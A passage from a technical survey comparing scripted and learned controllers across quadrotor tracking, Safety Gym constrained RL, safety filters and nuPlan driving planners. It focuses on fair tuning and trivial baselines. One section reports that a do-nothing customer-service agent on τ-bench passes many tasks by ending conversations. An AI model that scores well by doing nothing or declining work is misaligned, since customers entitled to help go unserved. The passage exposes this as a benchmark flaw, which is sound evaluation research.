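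Oddly, the script scored slightly lower, at 12.60, after the search tuned it for exactly these conditions. Chance could explain the difference, or the search may have stopped too early. The paper does not state how many settings the search tried.

The results were different when the team varied the drone's mass, inertia and thrust. They trained the agents and tuned the scripts with no variation, with up to 20% and with up to 40%, then tested them all with 20%. The agents did better, scoring between 13.35 and 13.56, while the scripts scored between 11.83 and 12.16. Tuning eight gains apparently cannot make up for a wrong mass in the formula. The project page of *Leveling the Playing Field* describes geometric control as more robust in this test, which contradicts both the table and the text of the paper.

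The agent thus did better when its training covered the test conditions, and far worse when the simulator left out an important effect. All the tests were simulated, so they cannot show how many such effects a real flight would add. They also measured tracking errors and missed balls rather than crashes.

### A procedure for matched tuning

The quadrotor study equalised the objective, the data and the preview. The search budget still has to be equalised, which requires a suitable unit. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) gives every RL method 30 trials of different settings, and each trial trains 20 agents for up to a million steps, for a total of up to 600 million steps per method. A trial for a script needs only enough test runs to score it. The 200 million steps that trained the quadrotor agent would cover 400,000 ten-second flights, enough to score 400 sets of gains on 1,000 flights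 each. An equal number of trials therefore gives the agent far more computation, so a paper should report both trials and simulator steps.

Scripted controllers may not need many tuning trials. Dao, Nguyen and Le (2026), in *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons*, tested 12 candidate settings for each of several scripted controllers. This moved a sliding-mode controller, which corrects at a fixed strength once the error leaves a narrow band, from last of four to first and cut its mean error from 1.105 m to 0.115 m. Testing 48 candidates instead of 12 improved no controller by more than 2 cm.

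The search range can matter more than the number of trials. Dao and colleagues initially let one gain of the sliding-mode controller vary more widely than the other parameters. When they restricted that gain to the common range, the controller's error on 50 fresh test conditions was 0.228 m, nearly the same as a PID controller's 0.231 m. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) describes a useful check for ranges that are too narrow. The check compares how often a setting falls within 5% of a limit in the best tenth of trials and in all trials. If the best trials cluster near a limit, the range needs to be wider.

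Fresh test runs are as important after a search for settings as they are after picking the best of several seeds. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, tuned RL agents on several standard tasks. On one, swinging up a two-link pendulum, the best settings from one search method did more than four times worse with new random seeds. Scripted controllers can also do worse on fresh runs. The untuned sliding-mode controller of Dao and colleagues completed all 50 flights in their first test, but strayed more than 10 metres off course in 2 of 50 fresh ones. Each finalist in a search should also get many validation runs. Dao and colleagues used a single flight per finalist, and for their geometric controller the larger search selected a slightly worse setting.

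Giving controllers equal information means matching what they sense, how far ahead they see, and how long they may compute. A simulator that pauses while the controller computes gives slow controllers time they would not have in flight. Dao and colleagues measured the computing times of four versions of MPC on a desktop computer and replayed them as delays. Three of the four then failed a manoeuvre that all had completed without delays. On a small onboard-class computer, all four failed until the team limited the optimiser to 100 iterations per command.

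A search can adjust the numbers in a script but cannot add a term that the script's author left out. In the quadrotor study, replacing the feedforward terms with an integral term gave the lowest score in the table, even after tuning. A control specialist would spot the missing terms by reading the equations, so it makes sense to have one review the script before the final test. An RL specialist should review the agent for the same reason. Few machine-learning groups include a control specialist, but Kunapuli's team had Kumar, who co-wrote one of the papers they credit with founding this type of control.

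Papers most often leave out the hours engineers spend on tuning. Kunapuli and colleagues report the half hour of training, but not the hours they spent designing the reward or discovering that the tolerance had to shrink in stages. A team has to log these hours from the start, because nobody can reconstruct them reliably afterwards.

### What no procedure can equalise

A scripted controller is often given the laws of motion, while a network has to learn their effects from experience. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) compares controllers for a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. One script uses the vehicle's exact equations of motion to cancel out its dynamics. This script needs no training, and its tracking error is 0.146 m, compared with 0.142 m and 0.231 m for the two best RL agents. But nobody has the exact equations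 for a real vehicle. Removing the script's model would be no fairer, because its formula requires one. A reasonable compromise is to give the script a model with realistic errors and train the agent in a simulator with the same errors.

The same amount of data also helps the agent more than the script. The quadrotor agent has 275,717 adjustable parameters, counting the second network that assists in training, so it can learn much more from 200 million steps than a script with eight gains can. Researchers can make the script more flexible. *TACO* (2025) uses a learned model to help choose a geometric controller's gains for each trajectory by predicting how well they will work. But this makes the controller a hybrid, so the test no longer compares a learned agent with a fixed script.

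Even a shared objective may suit one controller better. Researchers shape a reward so that a network can learn from it, and Kunapuli and colleagues adjusted theirs until the agent flew well. The geometric controller can remove the remaining error completely, which adds little to its score but could be the main reason to choose it for inspecting a power line at close range. A comparison always tests each controller together with its prior knowledge, its tuning method and the people who worked on it.

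### Weak agents against polished scripts

The opposite mistake is to test a well-developed script against an agent with too little training or an unsuitable reward. In the underwater study, two RL algorithms did clearly worse than the best two with the same reward and training budget. A paper that had tried only the weaker two would have reported an easy win for the scripts. Short training also makes a server autoscaling study, covered in the infrastructure section, hard to interpret.

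The most detailed evidence concerns programmatic policies, which are short programs that a search algorithm writes instead of a person. Several influential papers had reported that these programs handle situations outside their training better than neural networks do. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) revisits those experiments and changes how the networks are trained.

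In earlier tests on a car-racing simulator, programs completed unfamiliar tracks in all three runs, while neural agents crashed. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the reward had taught the agents to drive too fast for sharper bends, so they changed it to favour slower driving. Of 30 agents trained on the easier track, 13 learned to complete it. Of those, 76% also completed one new track and 69% completed another. Only 4 of 15 agents learned to complete the harder track, but all four also completed both of its test tracks. Driving too fast therefore explains much of the original failure, but the networks remained unreliable learners, since more than half never learned to complete their training track.

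In a second experiment, a simulated robot moves around a grid. The earlier programs saw only the neighbouring cells, while one of the networks they beat saw the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small network the same narrow view plus a record of its last action. After training on grids of at most 12 × 12 cells, it could handle grids of 100 × 100. For example, a network that sees only nearby cells can learn to follow the right-hand wall of a maze, which works at any size. Rajabpour and colleagues chose the network's settings from 216 combinations but describe no similar search for the programs, so the comparison may now favour the network.

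The third experiment, in which a car had to leave a tight parking space, had no clear winner. Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases and none of the 15 networks did, but the programs averaged a 16% success rate and the networks 18%. In the wider spaces used for training, the networks had succeeded 86% of the time.

Rajabpour and colleagues published a revised version, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, at a 2026 machine-learning conference. It argues that a controller generalises if its format can express a solution that works in new situations and the training method can find that solution. In the racing and grid experiments, the networks could express such a solution, but the original reward and observations kept training from finding it. A script beating a learned agent is therefore weak evidence about neural networks in general unless someone has tried to improve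 the agent's training.

The 2025 version also proposes a maze with wide corridors, where following a wall no longer works. A language model wrote a program that solved every test maze, while a network with memory reached the goal in about one in ten. But the program reads the positions of all the walls and the goal directly from the simulator, and the network apparently receives information only about the cells around it. Rajabpour and colleagues had corrected the same kind of unequal access to information in the grid experiment. A fair test would give the network the same positions as the program.

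## Measuring safety: constraint costs, do-nothing policies and safety filters

Even when two controllers are tuned with equal care, which one scores better can depend on how the benchmark measures safety. The quadrotor study measured everything with a single reward. Safe RL research more often uses two totals, a reward for doing the task and a cost for dangerous behavior.

### Reward, cost and a limit of 25

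In constrained RL, the agent has to solve the following problem over an episode of T steps:

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here r is the reward at each step, c is the cost, E is the average over many episodes, and d is a limit that a person chooses, which lets that person set the safety requirement directly. The alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every dangerous event, as Chae and colleagues did with 100 points per collision. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue against penalties because nobody can tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to be reckless, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

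OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) turned this formulation into a set of simulated robot tasks. The simplest robot, Point, has one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. The robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding obstacles. Some obstacles are solid or move around, but the most common ones, called hazards, are circles on the floor that the robot can cross at a cost. Each step has a cost of 1 if the robot makes any unsafe contact and 0 otherwise.

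In Safety Gym, the robot perceives its surroundings through simulated lidar. Each sensor responds to only one kind of object, so the robot receives separate readings for the goal and the hazards in every direction. Real lidar, which measures distances with a laser, cannot tell a goal from a hazard. The layout changes at random before each episode, which prevents the agent from memorising a route.

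An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set d to 25, so the robot may spend an average of 2.5% of its time in unsafe contact. Many later papers use the same limit. Because the limit applies to the average, a robot also meets it if it spends one whole episode in 40 inside a hazard and has no unsafe contact in the other 39. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) updated the simulator, added robots and tasks, and published SafePO, a library of 16 learning algorithms, but kept the limit of 25.

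### Two ways to enforce the limit

The Lagrangian method combines reward and cost in one formula but adjusts the penalty during training. The agent maximises

reward − λ · (cost − d),

where λ is the penalty per unit of cost. While the average cost is above d, the algorithm raises λ, so the agent becomes more careful. When the cost falls below d, λ falls too, though never below zero. This works like the integral term of a PID controller, and it has the same weakness: λ reacts late, so the cost tends to swing above and below the limit. One later variant adds the other two PID terms to dampen the swings.

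Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) is designed to keep the cost within the limit d at every update. It estimates how small changes to the network would affect reward and cost, then picks the one with the highest predicted reward among those that keep the predicted cost within d. If no small change would do that, it reduces the cost, regardless of reward, until the agent is back within the limit. The estimates are linear approximations, so the real cost can exceed the predicted one.

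Ray and colleagues tested both methods on 18 tasks with three seeds each. They also ran two standard RL algorithms, PPO and TRPO, without constraints, and used PPO as the reference. In the table, a violation of 1 means the agent exceeds the limit by as much as PPO does, and 0 means it meets the limit.

| Algorithm | Reward (PPO = 1) | Violation (PPO = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 |
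| TRPO, no constraint | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 |

The simpler Lagrangian method came close to meeting the limit but lost most of the reward. CPO kept more reward but removed only about 40% of the excess cost. This surprised Ray and colleagues because an earlier paper had found the opposite. They attribute the result to CPO's approximation errors. They tuned the settings by hand and caution that the results do not show the best each algorithm can do.

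Ji and colleagues showed that this caution was justified when they ran the same algorithms in different software libraries. On the basic task in which Point drives to a goal, OpenAI's version of Lagrangian PPO earned 66% of the unconstrained reward at 77% of the permitted cost, while SafePO's version earned 47% of the reward at 150% of the permitted cost. CPO earned about the same reward in both libraries, but its cost was 199% of the limit in OpenAI's version and 110% in SafePO's. On this task, the 2019 ranking of the two algorithms by how well they meet the limit therefore holds in OpenAI's library and reverses in SafePO. A new method that beats SafePO's Lagrangian PPO on this task may be benefiting from baseline slack, even though no script is involved.

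Simple methods also keep reappearing. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) returns to a plain penalty for unsafe moves but calculates its size automatically. The agent tracks the best and worst long-term rewards it expects from any situation, and the penalty is the difference between them. The method works with any RL algorithm and adds no settings to tune. The paper reports that it learns safe behaviour in complex continuous control tasks.

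### The missing script

Papers on constrained RL mostly compare learned algorithms with one another. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) compares its method with eight others, all learned. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) uses ten, also all learned. *Blending Controllers via Multi-Objective Bandits* (2020) combines a safe controller with a fast one on Safety Gym, both trained with RL.

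There seems to be no published result for a complete scripted controller on the Safety Gym or Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Two papers come close. *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* (2021) uses a hand-written danger index that rises as the robot gets nearer to an obstacle or approaches it faster, but the index only guides the training of a learned agent. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) uses hand-written controllers to generate training data. They steer a dot around a block through fixed waypoints, a much simpler task than those in Safety Gym.

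A script for the Point robot would not be hard to write. As *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) notes, the lidar reveals the direction of the goal immediately, even when the goal is out of view. The script could repeat three steps:

1. Turn towards the goal.
2. If the lidar shows a hazard within a set distance in that direction, turn to the nearest clear direction instead.
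3. Drive forward, slowly enough to stop before the nearest hazard ahead.

This leaves three numbers to tune: the distance, the strength of the turn and the top speed. Ray and colleagues trained each Point agent for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes. The same number of episodes would be enough to test 100 settings of the script on 100 layouts each.

It is unclear how well the script would do. It has a good chance in the basic version of the goal task, where the hazards are few and do not move. It could get stuck in the denser layouts of the harder version, and in the button tasks it would also have to predict the paths of moving obstacles. Doggo would be harder to script because it has to walk before it can avoid anything, and coordinating 12 joints by hand is hard. A fairer baseline there might be a hybrid controller that steers a learned gait with the same three steps. Without such tests,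 nobody knows whether the best constrained algorithms perform well on these tasks or only better than other constrained algorithms.

*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) compares traditional controllers, controllers that combine a physical model with learning, and RL agents on control performance, data efficiency and safety. The tasks include balancing a pole on a cart and flying a quadrotor. Unlike Safety Gym, which supplies only sensor readings and rewards, the benchmark gives a controller the equations of motion and the constraints in symbolic form, which MPC and similar methods need. A benchmark's interface thus partly determines which methods can compete. Experimenters can also disturb the controls and measurements or change the machine's mass to test what happens when the equations are wrong. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that these options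 may make safe-control-gym more suitable than Safety Gym for work that moves from simulation to real robots.

### Standing still

The easiest script to write for Safety Gym does nothing. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes the goal task's reward at each step as the distance the robot has moved closer to the goal, plus a bonus for reaching it. A robot that never moves therefore gets a reward of 0. If it starts outside the hazards and nothing can run into it, its cost is also 0, and no controller can beat it on cost.

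Some ways of ranking controllers are therefore misleading. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it. Under this rule, a parked robot beats unconstrained PPO and, on most tasks, CPO. On the six Doggo tasks, Lagrangian PPO averaged 0.0 times the reward of unconstrained PPO, so the agent gained practically nothing by moving. Dividing reward by cost, as Ji and colleagues do in one comparison, is also misleading. The ratio is undefined for a parked robot and infinite for a robot that moves forward a few centimetres without touching anything.

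Learned agents can do worse than standing still. Wagner and colleagues set the cost limit to 0 and ran the harder version of the Point goal task with five seeds. The table lists their results, followed in the last row by the score a motionless robot would get if it started clear of obstacles.

| Controller | Reward | Cost per episode | Episodes with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO (their method) | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
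| PPO with Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 100% |

CPO is worse than standing still in every column. Its reward is negative because the agent apparently learned to move away from the goal, which *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) explains is penalized. Three of the other baselines also had clearly negative rewards and positive costs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, since most were designed for a positive cost limit. With the limit at 0, for example, the Lagrangian λ can only rise, so the result depends heavily on its starting value.

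Wagner and colleagues guard against trivial policies by measuring "safe reward", the average reward over all episodes, with any episode that contains a violation counted as 0. A parked robot scores 0, and so does a fast robot that hits something in every episode. They also vary how strongly their method favours safety. The plotted results form an almost straight line, with higher reward at one end and more violation-free episodes at the other.

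Such a line is a frontier. A controller is on the frontier if no other controller is better on one measure without being worse on the other. Tuning can move a controller along the frontier, so a single point is weak evidence that one method is better than another. Hiratsuka and colleagues' braking rule showed a similar trade-off. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) tightened the cost limit for Lagrangian PPO in *HASARD*, a benchmark built on the video game Doom. The reward fell, although in some tasks by much more or less than the limit had.

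In the hardest version of a task where the agent collects health items and avoids poison, unconstrained PPO scored 53.16 with a cost of 68.27. When Tomilin and colleagues subtracted the cost from the reward during training, the agent learned a trivial policy of leaving almost every item alone, and scored 0.01 with a cost of 0.02. The best constrained algorithm scored 14.29 with a cost of 4.19.

### A coin flip as a baseline

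Another trivial policy can meet a limit on average cost by tossing a weighted coin before each episode to decide whether to run the unconstrained agent or leave the robot parked. If the unconstrained agent's cost is 1.93 times the limit, running it in 52% of episodes brings the average cost to the limit and keeps 52% of the reward. This requires no constrained learning. The table applies the calculation to the results that Ji and colleagues report for two goal tasks, one with the Point robot and one with a four-legged robot called Ant. It assumes that a parked robot has no cost.

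| Controller | Point: reward (PPO = 1) | Point: cost (limit = 1) | Ant: reward (PPO = 1) | Ant: cost (limit = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.81 |
| Coin flip between PPO and parking | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.47 | 1.50 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 1.10 | 0.19 | 0.55 |

Changing the coin's weight lets it match the cost of any algorithm whose cost is no higher than PPO's. At matched cost, the coin earns more than three of the eight constrained algorithms that Ji and colleagues tested on the Point task, and more than all eight on the Ant task. On the Ant task, CPO earns 0.19 at a cost of 0.55, and the coin would earn 0.30 at the same cost. The published averages come without error bars, so some of the closer comparisons on the Point task could be reversed, but the gaps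 on the Ant task are large.

The coin flip satisfies the constraint as written, even though nobody would want a robot that ignores every hazard in half of its episodes. A constrained algorithm that cannot beat it has therefore learned little about avoiding hazards efficiently. The coin flip also shows a weakness of limiting the average cost. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) point out that a cumulative budget suits fuel or total exposure but poorly describes a limit that applies at every moment, such as the force on a joint. Wagner and colleagues go further and argue that even one catastrophic failure is unacceptable. A limit of 0 would rule out the coin flip but still allow the parked robot.

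### A customer-service agent that does nothing

The problem extends beyond robots. τ-bench tests language models as customer-service agents for an airline and an online shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or orders in a database, but must follow a written policy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) says the agent succeeds if and only if the database ends up in the expected state, and calls this a rigorous criterion for whether the agent understood the task.

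In some tasks, however, the right answer is to refuse. If a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should look up the booking and decline, so the correct final database is the unchanged one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) tested an agent that ends the conversation immediately. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks. A few tasks also require certain text in the reply, and an agent that outputs all the data scored 40% and 9.6% on the same two sets.

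*MUA-RL* (2025) describes 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, so the do-nothing agent passes 19 airline tasks and about seven retail tasks. It also passes the same tasks every time. Researchers often report the chance that an agent passes the same task k times in a row. That chance falls as k grows if the agent is erratic, but on the airline tasks it stays at 38% for the do-nothing agent.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 language models from 2025 on the 50 airline tasks. The best scored 54%, and at least seven scored below the do-nothing agent's 38%, including one at 10%. On a scale where the do-nothing agent scores 0 and a perfect agent scores 100, the best model would score 26. The do-nothing agent never helps anyone who is entitled to help, so its higher score doesn't make it better at the job than the weaker models. But a model that scores below it must have failed some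 of the tasks that require no change, and wrongly cancelling a ticket can do more harm than ignoring a request.

Researchers still use the airline and retail tasks in the successor, τ²-bench. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) uses τ²-bench partly because its tools for reading data are separate from those for changing data, which lets evaluators check every change as the agent commits it. Such checks can catch a forbidden refund that a later action reverses. On their own, though, they would give a do-nothing agent a perfect record, because it never changes anything. Scoring only savings is the opposite mistake, since it would favor an autoscaling agent, discussed in the section on power grids, servers, buildings and traffic lights, that is the cheapest because it fails.

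### How a safety filter works

Constrained RL tries to build caution into the agent. A safety filter leaves the agent as it is and checks each action before the machine carries it out. One common kind relies on a barrier function h, a number that is positive while the machine is safe and reaches zero at the edge of the safe region. At every step, the filter

1. takes the action the agent proposes,
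2. predicts from a model how fast h would change under that action,
3. passes the action on if h would fall no faster than α·h per second, where α is a constant that an engineer sets, and
4. otherwise replaces it with the nearest action that meets this condition.

Because the permitted rate shrinks with h, the machine can approach the edge of the safe region but slows down before crossing it.

The braking rule from the first section makes a good barrier. For a car at speed v approaching a stationary obstacle, let

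h = gap − v²/(2a) − margin,

where a is the strongest possible deceleration. If the car brakes at a rate b, the gap shrinks by v metres per second, but the stopping distance also shrinks, by v·b/a. So h changes at a rate of −v + v·b/a, and step 3 requires

b ≥ a · (1 − α·h/v).

At 20 m/s, with a gap of 45 m, a margin of 5 m and a = 8 m/s², h is 15 m. With α = 1 per second, the filter requires at least 2 m/s² of braking. It leaves a proposed 3 m/s² unchanged and raises a proposed 0.5 m/s² to 2 m/s². At h = 0, the filter requires the full 8 m/s². A larger α lets the car brake later but requires it to brake harder, and in the limit the filter becomes the original rule. A filter is therefore also a scripted controller, and α needs tuning as the margin does.

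Other filters simulate the next few seconds to check whether a backup manoeuvre would still work, or calculate the whole safe region in advance. In a related approach, some driving planners refine a learned plan with rules, as the section on driving describes.

### Filtering need not cost performance

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved that a perfect filter need not make an agent slower or harder to train, even if it keeps overriding the agent. They define the safe region as all the states from which some controller could avoid failure forever. A perfect filter overrides an action only if the action could take the machine out of that region.

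The proof starts from the fact that every agent behind the filter is safe, so none can earn more reward than the best safe controller. That controller proposes only safe actions, which the filter leaves unchanged, so it earns the same reward with or without the filter. The best reward behind the filter therefore equals the best reward any safe controller can achieve. An ordinary RL algorithm that would find the best policy in an unfiltered environment will also find the best policy behind the filter, without any information about the filter, as long as training starts inside the safe region and the same filter stays in place afterwards.

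The theorem applies to the final result of training, not to how quickly training reaches it. It also doesn't cover filters that are too cautious. In the braking example, the filter with α = 1 requires some braking 15 m before the last safe braking point, so it rules out some safe driving and may lose some performance.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the Car robot. They trained an ordinary RL algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), with each of two filters and compared the results with CPO and unfiltered SAC. The first filter simulates each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop, and allows the action only if the car would come to rest safely. Over five seeds, the agent with this filter had no violations during training. The second filter uses a neural network to estimate whether a state is safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than either baseline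 had. Both filtered agents finished with at least as much reward as the baselines.

The tests were easier than usual in one respect, because the walls and pillars stayed in the same place in every episode. Oh and colleagues also had to train the backup manoeuvre and the safety estimate by RL in the simulator beforehand, and they reported violations only from the agent's later training. CPO learned much more slowly and had earned far less reward when the shared training budget ran out. On one task, it caught up when they let it train longer.

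### Does constrained RL have to beat a filtered agent?

These results suggest that an ordinary agent with a safety filter is a demanding baseline for constrained algorithms. If such an agent has no violations and loses no reward, researchers need to justify using a constrained algorithm that still hits obstacles in a third of its episodes. None of Wagner and colleagues' ten baselines has a filter, although they recommend adding safeguards to their own method when it is in use.

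Their reply is that filters typically need an accurate model of the machine and can take a lot of computation. Constrained RL needs neither a model nor a person who can describe the safe region. According to Oh and colleagues, calculating the safe region exactly becomes impractical beyond six continuous state variables, while Safety-Gymnasium has more than 40 observations and does not supply the equations of motion. Their simulating filter avoids both problems by running the simulator during every decision. A real robot has no perfect simulator of its surroundings, so the filter's record of zero violations may not carry over.

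The reply is weaker against the neural-network filter. Oh and colleagues trained it without equations, in the same kind of simulator that constrained RL uses, and it doesn't need to simulate anything at decision time. It doesn't guarantee safety, but neither does constrained RL. An agent with such a filter is therefore a fair baseline if the filter's training counts towards the budget. For the Point robot among fixed hazards, a filter that needs even less computation could calculate distances and closing speeds from the lidar, as the hand-written danger index already does.

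A filter that forbids any cost is too strict when the task only requires staying within a cost budget, as with battery charge or total radiation exposure. Constrained RL is the more natural tool for those tasks. For collisions, there is a strong case for using the filtered agent as a baseline.

A safety filter works as well with a script as with a learned agent. If a paper adds a filter to its learned agent and compares the result with an unfiltered script, the filter may account for the entire safety gain. Experimenters can check this by testing the script and the agent with and without the same filter, and by recording how often the filter intervenes.

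## Driving: rule-based and learned planners

The planner in a self-driving car uses the layout of the road and the positions of everything on it to choose a path and a speed for the next few seconds. Engineers have written planners by hand, trained them, and combined the two methods. Since 2023, many comparisons of these three kinds of planner have used the public benchmark nuPlan. At first, a planner based on a car-following rule from 2000 drove better on nuPlan than the learned planners.

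### The Intelligent Driver Model

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published the rule, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), to simulate traffic jams. It computes a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the car ahead and the closing speed Δv:

dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²], with s* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2√(a·b))

A person sets six parameters: the target speed v₀, the maximum acceleration a, a comfortable deceleration b, an exponent δ (usually 4), a standstill gap s₀, and a time T. The desired gap s* is the sum of s₀, the distance travelled in time T, and a term that grows with the closing speed.

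On an empty road the last term in the bracket vanishes, and the car accelerates until it nears v₀. Behind a car at the same speed, it settles at a gap slightly above s₀ + v·T. When it approaches a stationary car fast, the closing-speed term dominates and the car brakes at roughly (v²/2s)²/b. Here v²/2s is the constant deceleration that would just stop the car within the gap s, from the stopping-distance formula in the first section. The formula acts as a smooth version of the emergency braking rule. With b = 2 m/s², the car brakes at only 0.5 m/s² when 1 m/s² would be enough, and at 8 m/s² when 4 m/s² is needed.

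IDM does not steer, so on nuPlan a graph search finds a sequence of lanes to the destination, and the car follows their centre line.

### The 2023 nuPlan result

*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos et al., 2024) describes nuPlan, a simulator built on 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Each scenario starts from a recorded situation and lasts 15 seconds. An open-loop score measures how closely the planner's intended path matches the human driver's. Two closed-loop scores measure how well the planner drives. For the non-reactive score, all other road users repeat their recorded movements. For the reactive score, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controls the other cars, while pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording.

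The closed-loop score for a scenario is the product of four checks and a weighted average of four grades. The checks cover at-fault collisions, leaving the road, driving in the wrong direction and failing to make progress, and most failures bring the score to 0. The grades are for time to collision and progress (weight 5 each), speed limits (4) and comfort (2). Because of the progress check, a parked car cannot score well, whereas an agent that stayed still could do well in Safety Gym.

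*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten et al., 2023) tested rule-based and learned planners on 1,118 selected scenarios, now known as Val14.

| Planner | Type | Open loop | Closed loop, non-reactive | Closed loop, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
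| PDM-Open | learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM | rule | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | rule | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Recorded human drive | – | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule-based planner, beat every learned planner in closed loop but lost to all of them in open loop. Open-loop scoring penalizes IDM for taking a different lane from the human driver, even when it drives safely. In closed loop, the learned planners' errors compound, as is typical of imitation learning.

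A planner can get a high open-loop score without any information about other road users. PDM-Open, a small network that receives only the centre line of the route and the car's own motion over the last two seconds, had the best open-loop score of any planner. Given only the car's current motion, it still scored 69. On nuScenes, another driving dataset, a similar network that receives only the car's own status has an average error of 0.35 m against the human path, compared with 0.66 m for UniAD, a large model that works from camera images. nuPlan does at least give low scores to an even simpler baseline that drives straight ahead at constant speed (22 in open loop and 32 to 37 in closed loop).

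IDM's lead over Urban Driver depends on who trained Urban Driver. The nuPlan team's version scored 70 and 68 in the two closed-loop tests of a public challenge, just behind IDM's 75 and 72. Dauner and colleagues' version was 23 to 27 points behind IDM on Val14. They suspect that the training data and settings differed.

PDM-Closed, their improved rule, repeats five steps:

1. Assume that every other road user keeps its current speed and direction.
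2. Run IDM with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, along the centre line and along lines one metre to either side. This produces 15 proposals.
3. Simulate each proposal for four seconds, with the same kind of controller and vehicle model as nuPlan uses.
4. Score the results for safety, traffic rules, progress and comfort, and pick the best.
5. If even the best proposal would lead to a collision within two seconds, brake hard instead.

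PDM-Closed adds a crude form of MPC to plain IDM, which raises the score by 15 to 17 points. A planner that beat plain IDM by ten points would therefore still have scored below PDM-Closed, and its lead would have reflected what the second section calls baseline slack. Tuning alone would not have revealed this slack, because when Dauner and colleagues calibrated IDM, any single target speed made the car either too aggressive or too slow in some scenarios. In reactive traffic, PDM-Closed loses 4 points without the variety of target speeds, 3 without the sideways offsets, and 6 without the forecast of other road users.

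The 2023 challenge ranked 25 teams by the average of the three scores, which put PDM-Closed at a disadvantage. Its Val14 scores would average about 76, well below the third-place team's 85. Dauner and colleagues therefore added a network that adjusts the planned path only beyond the first two seconds. The simulator's controller uses only those first two seconds, so the network doubled the open-loop score without changing how the car drove. An early version of this hybrid won with 90 points, three ahead of the runner-up.

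### How far the benchmark favoured the rule

Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that reactive traffic may give IDM-based planners an unfair advantage, since the other cars behave just as the planner assumes. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, tested this by replacing the IDM cars most relevant to the planner with cars driven by a learned model, while the remaining road users follow the recording. They used a random set of scenarios and Test14-hard, a set of scenarios that PDM-Closed handles badly.

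The table adds scores with fully recorded traffic, most of them from *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025), which introduced Diffusion Planner, a network that generates a path by gradually removing noise from a random one. PlanTF is another network that imitates human drivers.

| Planner | Random: recorded traffic | Random: IDM traffic | Random: learned traffic | Hard: recorded traffic | Hard: IDM traffic | Hard: learned traffic |
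|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 70.4 | 72.4 | 70.8 | 56.2 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PDM-Closed | 90.1 | 91.6 | 90.6 | 65.1 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF | 85.6 | 78.9 | 85.0 | 69.7 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.2 | 83.2 | 88.5 | 76.0 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| Recorded human drive | 94.0 | 75.9 | 94.3 | 86.0 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

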